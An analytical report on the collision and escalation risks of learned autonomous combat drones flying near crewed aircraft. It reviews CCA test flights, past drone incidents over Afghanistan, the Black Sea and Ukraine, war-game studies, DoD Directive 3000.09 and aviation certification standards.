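In February 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A flew over the Mojave using Hivemind, Shield AI's mission autonomy software. *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Hivemind handled changes to its mission and demonstrated some initial behaviours. Anduril announced that the aircraft had used two companies' software in one flight (press release reprinted in Joint Forces News, *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software*, 2026). The operators switched from Hivemind to Anduril's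 own Lattice before landing (Shephard Media, *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests*).

Switchable software makes a poor program easier to replace, but it may also make the aircraft harder for a neighbouring pilot to predict, because two drones that look identical could react differently to the same turn. In the delivery-drone simulation by Sharifi and colleagues, most of the near collisions that remained after training involved drones with different policies.

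Air Force personnel then took over more of the work. In the spring, the service's Experimental Operations Unit ran YFQ-44A sorties from start to finish, and its commander said "a warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot" controlled the prototypes (Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*). In July, the drones shared local airspace with crewed aircraft during an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada (Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise*, 2026).

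By mid-September the YFQ-44A had flown alongside F-35s, but Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of crewed and uncrewed aircraft operating as a team (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). In November the Air Force's chief of staff listed teaming between the F-22 and CCA among the year's advances but gave no details (Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*).

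In early December two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Creech to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, assume crewed chase planes went with them, but the Air Force withheld the details. Emerald Flag mainly tests the networks that connect aircraft, sensors and commanders. This time the drones were due to join older and newer fighters in a mock attack on enemy air power. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, said beforehand that it would be small and that such steps would build trust in the drones.

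### Distances, operators and takeover

Nobody appears to have published the separation rules for any of these flights. "Alongside" could mean a few dozen metres or several kilometres, and the risk of collision depends on which. Officials did say how close the aircraft came in the X-62A's dogfights, so such distances are not always kept secret. Trevithick and Altman also link to an earlier article in which US Marines said that keeping wingman drones from hitting the crewed aircraft they accompany was still a challenge.

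DVIDS's *F-15EX returns to Pacific* (2026) describes CCA as semi-autonomous aircraft that human operators oversee. In one test of the YFQ-42A with Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software, a ground station switched on the autonomy, and an operator on the ground sent the aircraft commands for more than four hours (General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*).

Unlike the X-62A, the YFQ-42A has no safety pilot aboard. The ground station can switch the autonomy on and can presumably switch it off, but the company does not describe what the aircraft would do next. It might circle, hold its course or fly home, and any of these could be dangerous with another aircraft nearby. The public accounts also do not cover what happens if jamming cuts the link, or whether a pilot in a neighbouring fighter can stop the drone directly.

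### Production before the choice of software

On 17 June 2026, ten weeks after the crash and less than four weeks after flights resumed, the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production. It made the decision four months early and dropped the Y, which marks a prototype, from their names. Anduril's first batch is for testing, validation and eventual operational use (AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*). *General Atomics delivers FQ-42 Vengeance to Nevada air base* (Stassis, 2026) reports that an FQ-42 reached Creech in September for further tests.

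The Air Force has not yet chosen the main mission software. Six companies may compete for licences over six years. The Air Force picked Anduril, Collins and Shield AI for the first of two six-month rounds, and it plans to name one primary supplier by summer 2027. According to Military Times, it will pay the full fee only for software that provides a useful combat capability. The Air Force has not made public whether that includes keeping a safe distance from friendly aircraft.

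Ordering the aircraft first is reasonable if the software can be replaced later. But safe flights with one company's program are weak evidence that another's will be safe, and a new program may command manoeuvres that the autopilot has rarely flown. The order also commits the Air Force to a large fleet. In June it expected more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, and by December it planned for at least 500 by 2032.

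No operational unit appears to have received the aircraft for combat, and the Air Force's target for this is the end of the decade. Its independent test centre observed the July exercise to gather data for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process", its commander said in MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*. He did not say whether the testers record how close the drones come to crewed aircraft or how often an operator has to intervene.

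## Drone collisions and losses over Afghanistan, the Black Sea and Ukraine

The CCA prototypes have so far flown in tests and exercises, but older drones have flown in the same airspace as crewed aircraft in war zones since 2001. In 2011 a US drone and a US transport aircraft collided over Afghanistan. In 2023 a Russian fighter hit a US drone over the Black Sea, although Russia denies it. In 2024 a Russian drone flew out of control over Ukraine, and a Russian fighter apparently shot it down.

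There is no public evidence that a learned agent chose a manoeuvre in any of these incidents, so they do not indicate how often such agents would fly dangerously. The incidents do illustrate the conditions that learned agents would face: crowded airspace, opponents who fly close on purpose, and loss of control near or behind enemy lines. Keeping aircraft apart in these conditions depends heavily on procedures, which an opponent can disrupt by jamming.

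### A transport aircraft and a drone over Sharana, 2011

On 15 August 2011 a US Air Force C-130 was descending towards a base at Sharana in eastern Afghanistan when a drone struck its left wing between the two propellers. The drone was an RQ-7B Shadow, a 375-pound (170-kilogram) reconnaissance aircraft flown by an Army crew on the ground. The Washington Post's *War zones*, an investigation based on military accident files, reports that fuel poured from a gash in the wing. The C-130's crew shut down one engine and landed within two minutes, and nobody was hurt. Almost a minute later, the drone's operator told the control tower that he had lost track of his aircraft.

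An Air Force spokesman called the damage light, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2011) lists torn skin along the front of the wing, bent wing spars and a broken propeller blade.

People directed both aircraft. The military never published its finding on who was at fault. An Army colonel responsible for drones said that the Shadow was where it was supposed to be and that the C-130's crew were not "where they thought they were" (sUAS News (2011)). He had an interest in defending the drone, but later evidence partly supports him. sUAS News' *Hercules did run down RQ-7B in Afghanistan* (2013), citing what it presented as the unreleased finding, attributed the collision to the C-130's departure from procedure and to the management of the airspace, including the controller's inexperience. The Washington Post obtained files in which the official cause was censored,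 but which show that the controller was temporarily demoted and retrained. Two Pentagon officials told the newspaper that the drone's operator was not to blame.

Even the height of the collision is uncertain. The Washington Post puts it a quarter of a mile (400 metres) above the ground, while the purported finding puts the drone at 4,500 feet (1,370 metres). The lower figure fits better with a landing two minutes later, because it requires a descent of about 660 feet per minute, a normal rate on an approach, rather than 2,250. The 2011 article placed the drone's holding pattern "4,500 ft. off the end of the runway", so someone may have mistaken a distance for a height.

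The main protection was the controller, who had assigned the drone a place to wait. If that failed, the C-130's crew had to see the drone themselves. If its wings spanned 5 metres and the aircraft were closing at 80 metres per second, the drone would be one kilometre away about 12 seconds before impact. It would look roughly half as wide as the full moon, and its wings would be a thin line. Most US military drones had no radar or anti-collision system, according to The Washington Post. Officials told the newspaper of only one earlier mid-air collision involving a drone, between a helicopter and a small hand-launched aircraft in Iraq.

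### A fighter and a drone over the Black Sea, 2023

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted US surveillance drone. U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023) reports that the fighters flew in front of the drone and dumped fuel on it several times. One then struck its propeller, and US forces had to bring the drone down in the sea. The US general in charge of air forces in Europe said both aircraft had nearly crashed.

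Russia's Defence Ministry denied any contact and said the drone had crashed after an abrupt manoeuvre (Meduza's *Russia's Defense Ministry denies collision between Russian Su-27 fighter plane* (2023)). It also accused the United States of flying the drone, with its transponders off, towards the Russian border and into an area that Russia had temporarily restricted (Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia says US drone threatened Crimea and fell in Black Sea itself* (2023)).

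Two days later the United States released video from the drone. U.S. European Command's *Camera footage release from U.S. Air Force MQ-9 interaction with Russian SU-27* (2023) describes two passes. The propeller was undamaged after the first. On the second, the fighter came closer, the picture disappeared for about a minute, and when it returned one of the propeller's blades was damaged. The US military had shortened the video, but new damage between the two views of the propeller is strong evidence of contact, and Russia's account does not explain the damage. The video is weaker evidence of what the pilot intended. European Command spoke of a "lack of competence", which would fit a failed attempt to harass the drone.

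On the US account, a human pilot in the other aircraft chose to make the dangerous manoeuvre. Auto ACAS would have helped little against a pilot who wanted to be close and shared no escape path. Rules between states about conduct in the air help only if pilots follow them. An operator would also have struggled to take over and correct a learned agent's reaction. The first pass disrupted the video and the second cut it off, so the operator would have lost sight of the fighter.

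### A runaway drone over Ukraine, 2024

On 5 October 2024, videos of two aircraft over Kostiantynivka, in eastern Ukraine, appeared. The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024) describes two vapour trails, one behind the other, and a streak of smoke that left the rear aircraft and hit the front one. A local official first said that Ukrainian forces had shot down a Russian warplane (ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east*), but a source in Ukraine's military then told RBC-Ukraine that the shot had come from the Russian side.

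The aircraft turned out to be an S-70 Okhotnik, a large stealthy drone that Russia designed to accompany its Su-57 fighter, as the CCA drones are meant to accompany the F-35. RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) states as fact that Russia shot the drone down after it flew uncontrolled into Ukrainian territory. The attacker was probably a Su-57, but this is less certain.

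Nobody has established why control of the S-70 failed. The Express Tribune mentions possible jamming, The Independent mentions a malfunction, and RBC-Ukraine cites pro-war Russian channels that mention a failed test. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims* cites a report that a Su-57 and the S-70 had taken off together from a base about 600 kilometres from the front to test the drone in combat conditions.

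A learned agent is harder to rule out in the loss of the S-70 than in the other two incidents. A Russian defence official had announced that the S-70 would receive artificial intelligence for better manoeuvring and autonomous attacks, according to Frontliner's *The downed Russian Sukhoi S-70 Okhotnik-B drone in Ukraine*. But the announcement does not show that the lost prototype carried such software, and "artificial intelligence" could also mean hand-written programs.

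The Su-57 was probably the last safeguard available. Its pilot may have been trying to regain control of the drone or may have had orders to destroy it before Ukraine could capture it, but both explanations are speculation. In either case, the pilot would have had to follow a drone that no longer responded to commands, staying close enough to act but far enough away to avoid a collision if it turned suddenly.

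### Altitude blocks

The simplest way to separate aircraft by procedure is to assign them different bands of height. A drone might stay below 3,000 feet while transports cross above 4,000. An ordinary altimeter measures air pressure, which radio jamming does not affect. However, a landing aircraft must descend through the lower bands, so near a runway someone also has to coordinate times or routes.

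Altitude blocks also depend on everyone measuring height the same way. Crews set their altimeters to the local pressure, which changes with the weather, and they usually receive the current reading by radio. If jamming prevents an update and the pressure falls by 10 hectopascals, an aircraft with the old setting flies about 270 feet lower than its altimeter shows, which is more than a quarter of a 1,000-foot gap.

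A drone that takes its height from satellites creates a larger problem. Warm air expands, so the pressure that an altimeter associates with 10,000 feet occurs higher up on a hot day. If the air is 20 degrees Celsius warmer than the standard used to calibrate altimeters, the difference is about 7 percent, and a crewed aircraft whose altimeter reads 10,000 feet is really at about 10,700. A drone holding 11,000 feet by satellite would then be only 300 feet above it, even with both aircraft's instruments working correctly. An opponent could close that gap by spoofing the drone's height by 300 feet.

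### Reserved airspace

Planners can instead close an area of the map to other traffic for a set period. This suits drones that search one place for hours. At Search's rate of inertial drift, a drone that loses satellite navigation for an hour could be 0.8 nautical miles out of place. Neighbouring areas would therefore have to be 1.6 nautical miles (3 kilometres) apart to allow for two drones drifting towards each other. A spoofed drone could stray further.

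Jamming can also prevent controllers from telling an approaching crew that an airspace closure has been extended by half an hour, so the crew may fly into the closed area as originally planned. A longer closure would help, but it would keep out other aircraft that may need the airspace to avoid enemy fire.

An airspace reservation separates only the aircraft whose operators accept it, and an opponent can ignore it. The Black Sea dispute was partly about whose reservations counted. Russia had declared large areas near Crimea off-limits, but no country can claim limits on territory outside its own borders (The Christian Science Monitor's *US drone-Russian jet collision swirls in debate. What happened?*).

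### Behaviour after a lost link

According to The Washington Post, a US military drone that loses contact with its operator circles until the link returns, and is supposed to fly back to base automatically if the link stays down. Most interruptions last a few seconds and do no harm. The procedure also helps prevent collisions, because other crews can avoid a drone if they know where it will circle and which way it will fly home.

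A drone's planned response to a lost link does not always work. In July 2008 a ground station controlling three Predator drones over Afghanistan lost power. When the power came back several minutes later, two of the drones were circling as planned, but the third had disappeared. The newspaper found that links had failed around the time of the crash in more than a quarter of the accidents it examined, although an accident can also cause the link to fail.

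Sharp banks and rapid descents can also interrupt a satellite link, since the antenna may no longer point at the satellite. An operator supervising a learned agent could therefore lose the link during a hard, unexpected turn, when they would most want to stop the manoeuvre.

An opponent with a jammer can trigger a drone's lost-link plan at a time of its choosing. A drone that circles at a known point is an easy target, and jamming a whole area could send many drones home at once. If they return to the same base by similar routes, they could collide unless planners have given each a different height or arrival time. If a drone starts for home only after a fixed period of silence, an opponent could also jam it intermittently, letting a short message through now and then to restart the clock and keep the drone circling until it runs low on fuel. Whether this would work depends on the drone's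 design.

False navigation signals do more damage because the drone carries out its lost-link plan in the wrong place. It may circle across another aircraft's route or fly home over enemy territory, and without the link an operator cannot notice and correct the error.

A drone with mission autonomy might not circle at all after losing contact. Laird, in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), expects autonomous weapons to be able to carry on alone when an opponent jams their links. This ability gives air forces a reason to buy them, but a drone that keeps fighting after it loses contact is much harder for the crew of a nearby aircraft to avoid than one that circles at a known height.

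### Destroying a drone on purpose

A military can still destroy a drone it can no longer control. In September 2009, US fighters shot down an armed Reaper that had stopped responding to its crew and flown across Afghanistan, nearly reaching Tajikistan. Between 2006 and 2012, US pilots who still had a working link deliberately flew drones with failing engines into mountainsides six times, because under the guidelines this was safer than risking a crash on people near an airfield (The Washington Post). Operators also deliberately brought down the MQ-9 over the Black Sea in open water.

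The decision to shoot down a drone is harder when people live below. A US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, once strayed towards Washington, and its operators took about 20 minutes to regain control. Admiral James Winnefeld said the choice was whether to let it fly over the capital region, hope that it ran out of fuel over a field, or shoot it down (IEEE Spectrum). Debris from the S-70 damaged several private houses in Kostiantynivka, though RBC-Ukraine reports no injuries. Ukraine still obtained the wreckage, which the shot may have been meant to prevent.

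Each way of destroying a drone depends on something that an opponent can take away. An order to crash needs a working link, and a pilot who aims for an empty mountainside needs to know where the drone is. An automatic self-destruct triggered at a boundary needs correct navigation, since a spoofed drone might cross the border intact or blow up beside a friendly aircraft. A fighter can destroy a drone that doesn't respond to commands, but has to find it first. In July 2011 a Predator vanished over Afghanistan after its satellite links failed, and hours of searching by radar and from the air did not find it, even though the weather was clear and no opponent was trying to hide it.

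### After the Black Sea collision

The reported reactions to the collision were diplomatic. President Biden's national security adviser briefed him (WHYY's *U.S.: Russian fighter jet hits American drone over Black Sea* (2023)). The State Department summoned Russia's ambassador, who called the incident a provocation (The Daily Beast's *Russia Denies Downing U.S. Drone Over Black Sea*). The two countries' defence ministers then spoke by telephone.

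The United States continued the flights. According to Russia's defence ministry, Russia sent a Su-30 to intercept another MQ-9 over the Black Sea in August 2023, and the drone turned back (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Russia's Defence Ministry intercepts US drone over Black Sea waters*, 2023). The collision had not led to a military clash or ended the close encounters.

The outcome might have been different if the Su-27 had also crashed and its pilot had died, which Hecker's statement suggests nearly happened. The calm outcome is therefore limited evidence about collisions in general, because it was by chance that only the drone was lost.

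### War games on the loss of a drone

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether governments react more mildly to losing a drone than to losing a crew, an idea he calls remote-controlled restraint. He reasons that decision-makers feel less anger when an opponent has destroyed only a machine, and see less need to weaken that opponent.

He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team acted as a US planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. For four teams the aircraft was a Predator drone. For the other three it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

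| What the teams recommended or discussed | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crew lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| A mission to recover remains or deal with wreckage | 1, if easy | 2 |
| Weakening Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Punishing Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Fear that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Fear of appearing weak | 3 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone joked about it, but they still proposed protests, fighter escorts or a show of force, and most worried about appearing weak. One player said, "We are not going to war over a Predator," and the teams judged an airstrike too dangerous a response when only a machine had been lost.

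Seven games are too few for firm statistics, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment had a 1 in 35 chance of putting exactly those three in the crewed group.

The games alone cannot separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of four deaths. A survey of 158 US officers helped to separate them by varying what happened to the pilot. On average, the officers chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. They chose from five options, the strongest of which was a limited airstrike on the missile site.

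Real events fit the pattern, though they are not controlled comparisons. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. President Trump said that a person aboard would have made "a big, big difference".

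The players were all Americans with military experience, but civilian leaders would often make the final decision and might worry more about public opinion. Nobody played Katunia, so the games ended before the other side could respond. The Predator was also old and cheap, at about $4 million, and one player called it mostly disposable. A military might react more strongly to losing a rare stealth drone, or to a series of losses that left it short of aircraft.

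Restraint may also encourage more incidents. In a separate war game, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down drones if they expect no serious response. In Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a later talk, he expects drones to cause more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a dissertation that models two major powers mathematically, finds that autonomous weapons may make war slightly more likely by improving the chances of success, lowering the economic cost and increasing the political benefit of fighting. More frequent encounters would create more opportunities for collisions, even if each crisis did not escalate.

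### War games on thinking machines

The opposing view is that autonomous systems inflame crises because people cannot predict what the systems will do. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a RAND report, describes a war game set in a future where China dominates its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance its power. All sides have autonomous systems. Players signalled their resolve by setting their systems to different levels of autonomy, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation.

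Wong, the lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone much caring. But in the game the fighting went on to kill people, and "it was a different game after that". The machines had escalated in ways the human players did not expect and could not manage.

This evidence comes from one scenario, in a report that its authors describe as exploratory. A war game also depends on its designers' and players' assumptions about how future machines would behave. It can show a plausible route to escalation, but not how often a real learned agent would take it. As far as the published summary shows, the researchers did not run matching games without autonomous systems, so it is hard to separate the effect of the machines from that of a tense scenario.

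Laird, who contributed to the same report, describes how the misunderstanding might arise. During a conflict, one side may reduce its operations to signal that it wants to talk. A person might recognise the signal, but a machine programmed to exploit every opportunity might attack instead. It could also misidentify a show of resolve as preparation for a strike. The machine might act too quickly for leaders to correct either error. Laird gives no example of this happening.

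CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* provides some evidence against the alarm. In early 2023, CSIS ran crisis games as a randomised trial, varying what players knew about the level of AI in a rival's forces. This had no observable effect on strategy, and players still tried to combine diplomatic, economic and military measures. But the games did not test how a government would react after an autonomous aircraft had done something dangerous.

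### Who dies and what the manoeuvre meant

The two views conflict less than they appear to, because their war games concern different losses. Lin-Greenberg's players had lost their own drone to a missile. If a learned agent hits an enemy fighter, its owner may lose an uncrewed aircraft and the other side a pilot. The owner might then stay calm while the other government reacts as it would to any attack on its people. Lin-Greenberg's results and RAND's both suggest that restraint weakens when people are killed.

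The attack in Lin-Greenberg's scenario was also clearly deliberate, because it used a missile. After a collision, the other government would have to decide whether the drone's operator ordered the manoeuvre, the agent chose it as a tactic, or the navigation failed. The drone's owner could release video and flight data, as the United States did in 2023. That worked well because the dispute was over whether the two aircraft had touched. Flight data can show that an agent turned left, but not necessarily why, as with the interceptor drone's unexplained rudder swings. If such an agent had been flying the MQ-9, the United States would have found it harder to answer Russia's claim that the drone manoeuvred abruptly.

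The risk of misunderstanding is a reason to agree in advance on what drones will do near other aircraft. The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop war game on how uncrewed systems could avoid colliding with China's. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols for drones even if China refuses them or later breaks them (Breaking Defense, 2024).

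## The US directive on autonomous weapons and the rules for air encounters

No rule in force appears to specifically cover a learned agent that turns unexpectedly near another aircraft. The main US policy on military autonomy concerns the use of weapons rather than flying. Airworthiness standards partly fill this gap, but they do not yet seem to include an established way to approve an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Agreements on encounters between armed forces are mostly written for human crews. The United States and China have not said whether their new channel for AI incidents would cover a drone collision.

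### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected.

Testing must give enough confidence that both kinds will work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It must include an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. Dogfights like those of the X-62A, against an F-16 that reports its own position, would not meet this standard on their own. The directive sets no acceptable failure rate and leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to later work, which a senior official oversees.

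After the first operational tests, developers must check that further changes have not weakened critical safety features. Testers look for new "operating states", and the department's test director can order extra tests of each one. This works well for software with programmed modes such as search, attack and return. But a retrained policy can keep the same modes, inputs and outputs and still turn differently. The directive defines an operating state broadly, as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status, but gives no method for applying this definition to a neural network.

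Test teams must also show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly to correct unintended behaviour, though each correction then needs testing too.

The directive requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break it off or get further input from the operator. If jamming has cut the link to the operator, the weapon can only break off. This does not rule out a collision, because a drone that has abandoned an attack can still turn across its wingman's path.

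The directive requires clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off. The department's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. Neither sets a time limit for deactivation, although two jets in a nose-to-nose pass may be about a second from collision. They also don't specify what should fly an uncrewed aircraft once someone has switched off its agent.

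Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the expected countermeasures requires a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different military AI project, about a 2021 memo on responsible AI. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey did not cover compliance with the directive, the sample was small (ten of more than 300 projects), and some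 projects were at an early stage. Still, the directive requires a monitoring regime before senior officials approve a weapon for fielding, so uncertainty about monitoring could become a problem later.

### An unarmed aircraft that swerves

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, whether or not they are autonomous. It would therefore not apply if a learned agent flying an unarmed reconnaissance drone beside a crewed tanker turned without warning and hit it. An earlier text quoted by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, also excluded "unarmed, unmanned platforms".

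If the drone carries missiles, the directive covers its design and testing, but a collision is still outside the directive's main focus, which is unintended engagements. It defines these as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. A drone that hits a nearby aircraft without firing its missiles has not obviously used force against anything.

Under the directive's definition of failure, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level, even though the listed causes of failure include jamming, spoofing and unanticipated situations. The directive covers collisions mainly through a separate requirement to follow Military Standard 882E, the department's general standard for system safety.

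| Aircraft and event | Does the directive apply? | Does the aircraft need senior review? | Is the event an unintended engagement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unarmed drone swerves into a neighbour | No | No | No |
| An armed drone does so, and an operator selects its targets | Yes | No | Probably not |
| An armed drone does so, and it selects its own targets | Yes | Yes, with some exceptions | Probably not |
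| An explosive interceptor destroys the wrong aircraft | Yes | Depends on who selects targets and on its use | Yes |

The case in the last row resembles that of the interceptor drone in the first section, which chased a bird or another aircraft that its operators had mistaken for the target. That drone carried no explosive, but the directive is meant to prevent the same mistake with an armed one.

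In the directive, "semi-autonomous" refers to the choice of targets, so an aircraft that chooses every turn itself can still be semi-autonomous. Replacing a hand-written manoeuvring program with a learned one would not by itself trigger the senior review.

The directive also defines fielding as operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments", so drones can fly near crewed aircraft in an exercise such as Emerald Flag before any fielding review. Other safety rules still apply.

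### The order to update the directive

The 2023 version may not be in force for long. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June 2026, which makes the deadline 3 September.

The 2023 version of the directive appears to be the latest public text. Scharre (2023), in the commentary *NOTEWORTHY*, called it the first major policy update since 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also gives January 2023 as the date of the most recent update.

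Proposals for the new version of the directive focus on definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing ones, and CSIS wants to count the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon in its own right. Neither change would necessarily make the directive cover an unarmed drone's swerve.

The White House memorandum's definition of robustness could matter more. It describes robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", while the AI principles in the 2023 directive call for testing within a system's defined uses. If the update adopts the broader definition, developers would have to consider what an agent does when an opponent forces it into situations outside its training.

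Congress may also set requirements. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes proposals for human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. These requirements are probably part of the Senate's annual defence bill. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the full Senate had not taken up that bill by mid-November, and the bill will expire unless Congress passes a final version by 3 January 2027.

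### Airworthiness and run-time assurance

Military airworthiness rules apply to aircraft with or without weapons. The US services use a common handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, which lists criteria for structures, flight controls, software and other parts. Each service's airworthiness authority selects the criteria that suit an aircraft and decides what evidence to accept. In the handbook, airworthiness is a property of a particular configuration, flown within approved uses and limits. On that view, a retrained policy is a new configuration, even if the hardware is unchanged.

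Military Standard 882E, which the directive names, sorts software by how much control it has over dangerous equipment. In the highest category, nothing can detect a problem and intervene before an accident. In the next, independent safety mechanisms have time to do so. A monitor on a drone therefore helps only if it can act in time, which depends on how close the other aircraft is.

For the most critical software, the standard calls for analysis of the requirements, design and code, along with thorough testing. Analysing the code is less useful for a learned agent, because its behaviour depends on parameters set during training.

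ASTM F3269 offers a way round this difficulty. ASTM International, a standards organisation, first published it for drones in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. For run-time assurance, it requires engineers to check the monitor, the switch and at least one recovery function to a level that matches the danger. The monitored function can be a neural network.

The standard provides an architecture, and engineers must work out the timing for each aircraft. Take again two aircraft flying side by side, 150 metres apart, and suppose that they must never come within 30 metres. The agent turns towards its neighbour at 30 metres per second squared, and the recovery function can turn away equally hard. Stopping the sideways movement takes as long, and as much distance, as building it up, so the recovery must begin after t seconds, where

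2 × ½ × 30 × t² = 150 − 30, so t = 2 seconds.

If detection, switching and rolling take a total of 0.8 seconds, the monitor has to react 1.2 seconds after the turn begins, when the aircraft are about 128 metres apart. A monitor that reacts this early will also interrupt many harmless turns.

The ASTM standard F3269 binds a developer only if an aviation authority or a contract calls for it. Hobbs and colleagues found in their analysis of formation flight that the recovery function can rely on a false position, and F3269 does not solve this problem.

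### Certifying machine learning in civil aircraft

Civil aviation has stricter certification rules, but they do not fit learned software well. Under the usual software standard, DO-178C, developers trace code back to written requirements and test whether the code meets them. No single number in a neural network corresponds to a requirement such as "do not turn towards nearby traffic".

Testing cannot replace this tracing. For airliners, a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this in flight would take about three billion hours without such a failure, according to the zero-failure calculation used for the X-62A.

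The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an alternative called learning assurance. Developers first define the conditions in which the system must work. They then show that the training data cover those conditions, test the trained model on separate data, and test it again after installing it on the aircraft's computer. In contested airspace the first step is the hardest, because an opponent looks for conditions that the developers left out.

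EASA held a public consultation on its first detailed regulatory proposal for AI from November 2025 to February 2026. The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint process standard, known as ARP6983 and ED-324. The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap in 2024 that distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service.

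EASA's 2024 guidance covered supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns. EASA left reinforcement learning for later. The planned first edition of the joint standard also concentrates on supervised learning, so it would suit the networks that copy the ACAS Xu table, but not a dogfighting agent. As of late 2026, no civil authority appears to have certified a flight-control policy trained by reinforcement learning.

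These efforts could still help armed forces, because methods for recording training data, freezing a version of an agent and defining its limits would make a military agent easier to investigate after an accident. But military aircraft generally do not need civil certification, and the methods assume that no adversary is trying to defeat the agent.

### Due regard for civil aircraft

The most general rule between states is Article 3(d) of the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty on international civil aviation. It requires governments to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their own state aircraft, but the convention does not regulate military aircraft directly. The article sets no minimum distance and does not protect other military aircraft.

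US procedures describe due regard as a phase of flight in which the aircraft's commander takes responsibility for keeping clear of all other aircraft. The crew may do this by flying in clear weather, staying within radar coverage and radio range of a ground station, or using an onboard radar good enough to keep the aircraft clear of others.

Due regard assumes a responsible commander but does not strictly require a pilot who can talk. A government could comply by giving a drone suitable sensors and a checked avoidance system. A government would struggle to defend flying a learned agent near airliners if the agent needs other aircraft to broadcast their positions but does not broadcast its own. TCAS, the airliner's collision-warning system, also cannot detect a drone without a working transponder.

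The international signals for interception depend on pilots to give and recognise them. A military pilot rocks the aircraft's wings to tell a civil pilot to follow, and the civil pilot does the same in reply. Engineers could program a drone to give or recognise these signals, but an agent trained without them would not have learned to respond.

### Agreements between armed forces

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after a series of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It requires aircraft commanders to use the greatest caution when approaching the other side's aircraft and ships, and forbids simulated attacks on them. It sets no fixed distance, so commanders have to judge how close is safe.

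That judgement is hard to transfer to software. Developers have to turn "greatest caution" into a number in a reward function or a limit in a safety filter, and two countries may choose different values. If one side's drones keep 150 metres away and the other side's pilots regard anything under 500 metres as a threat, both sides may believe they are obeying the agreement.

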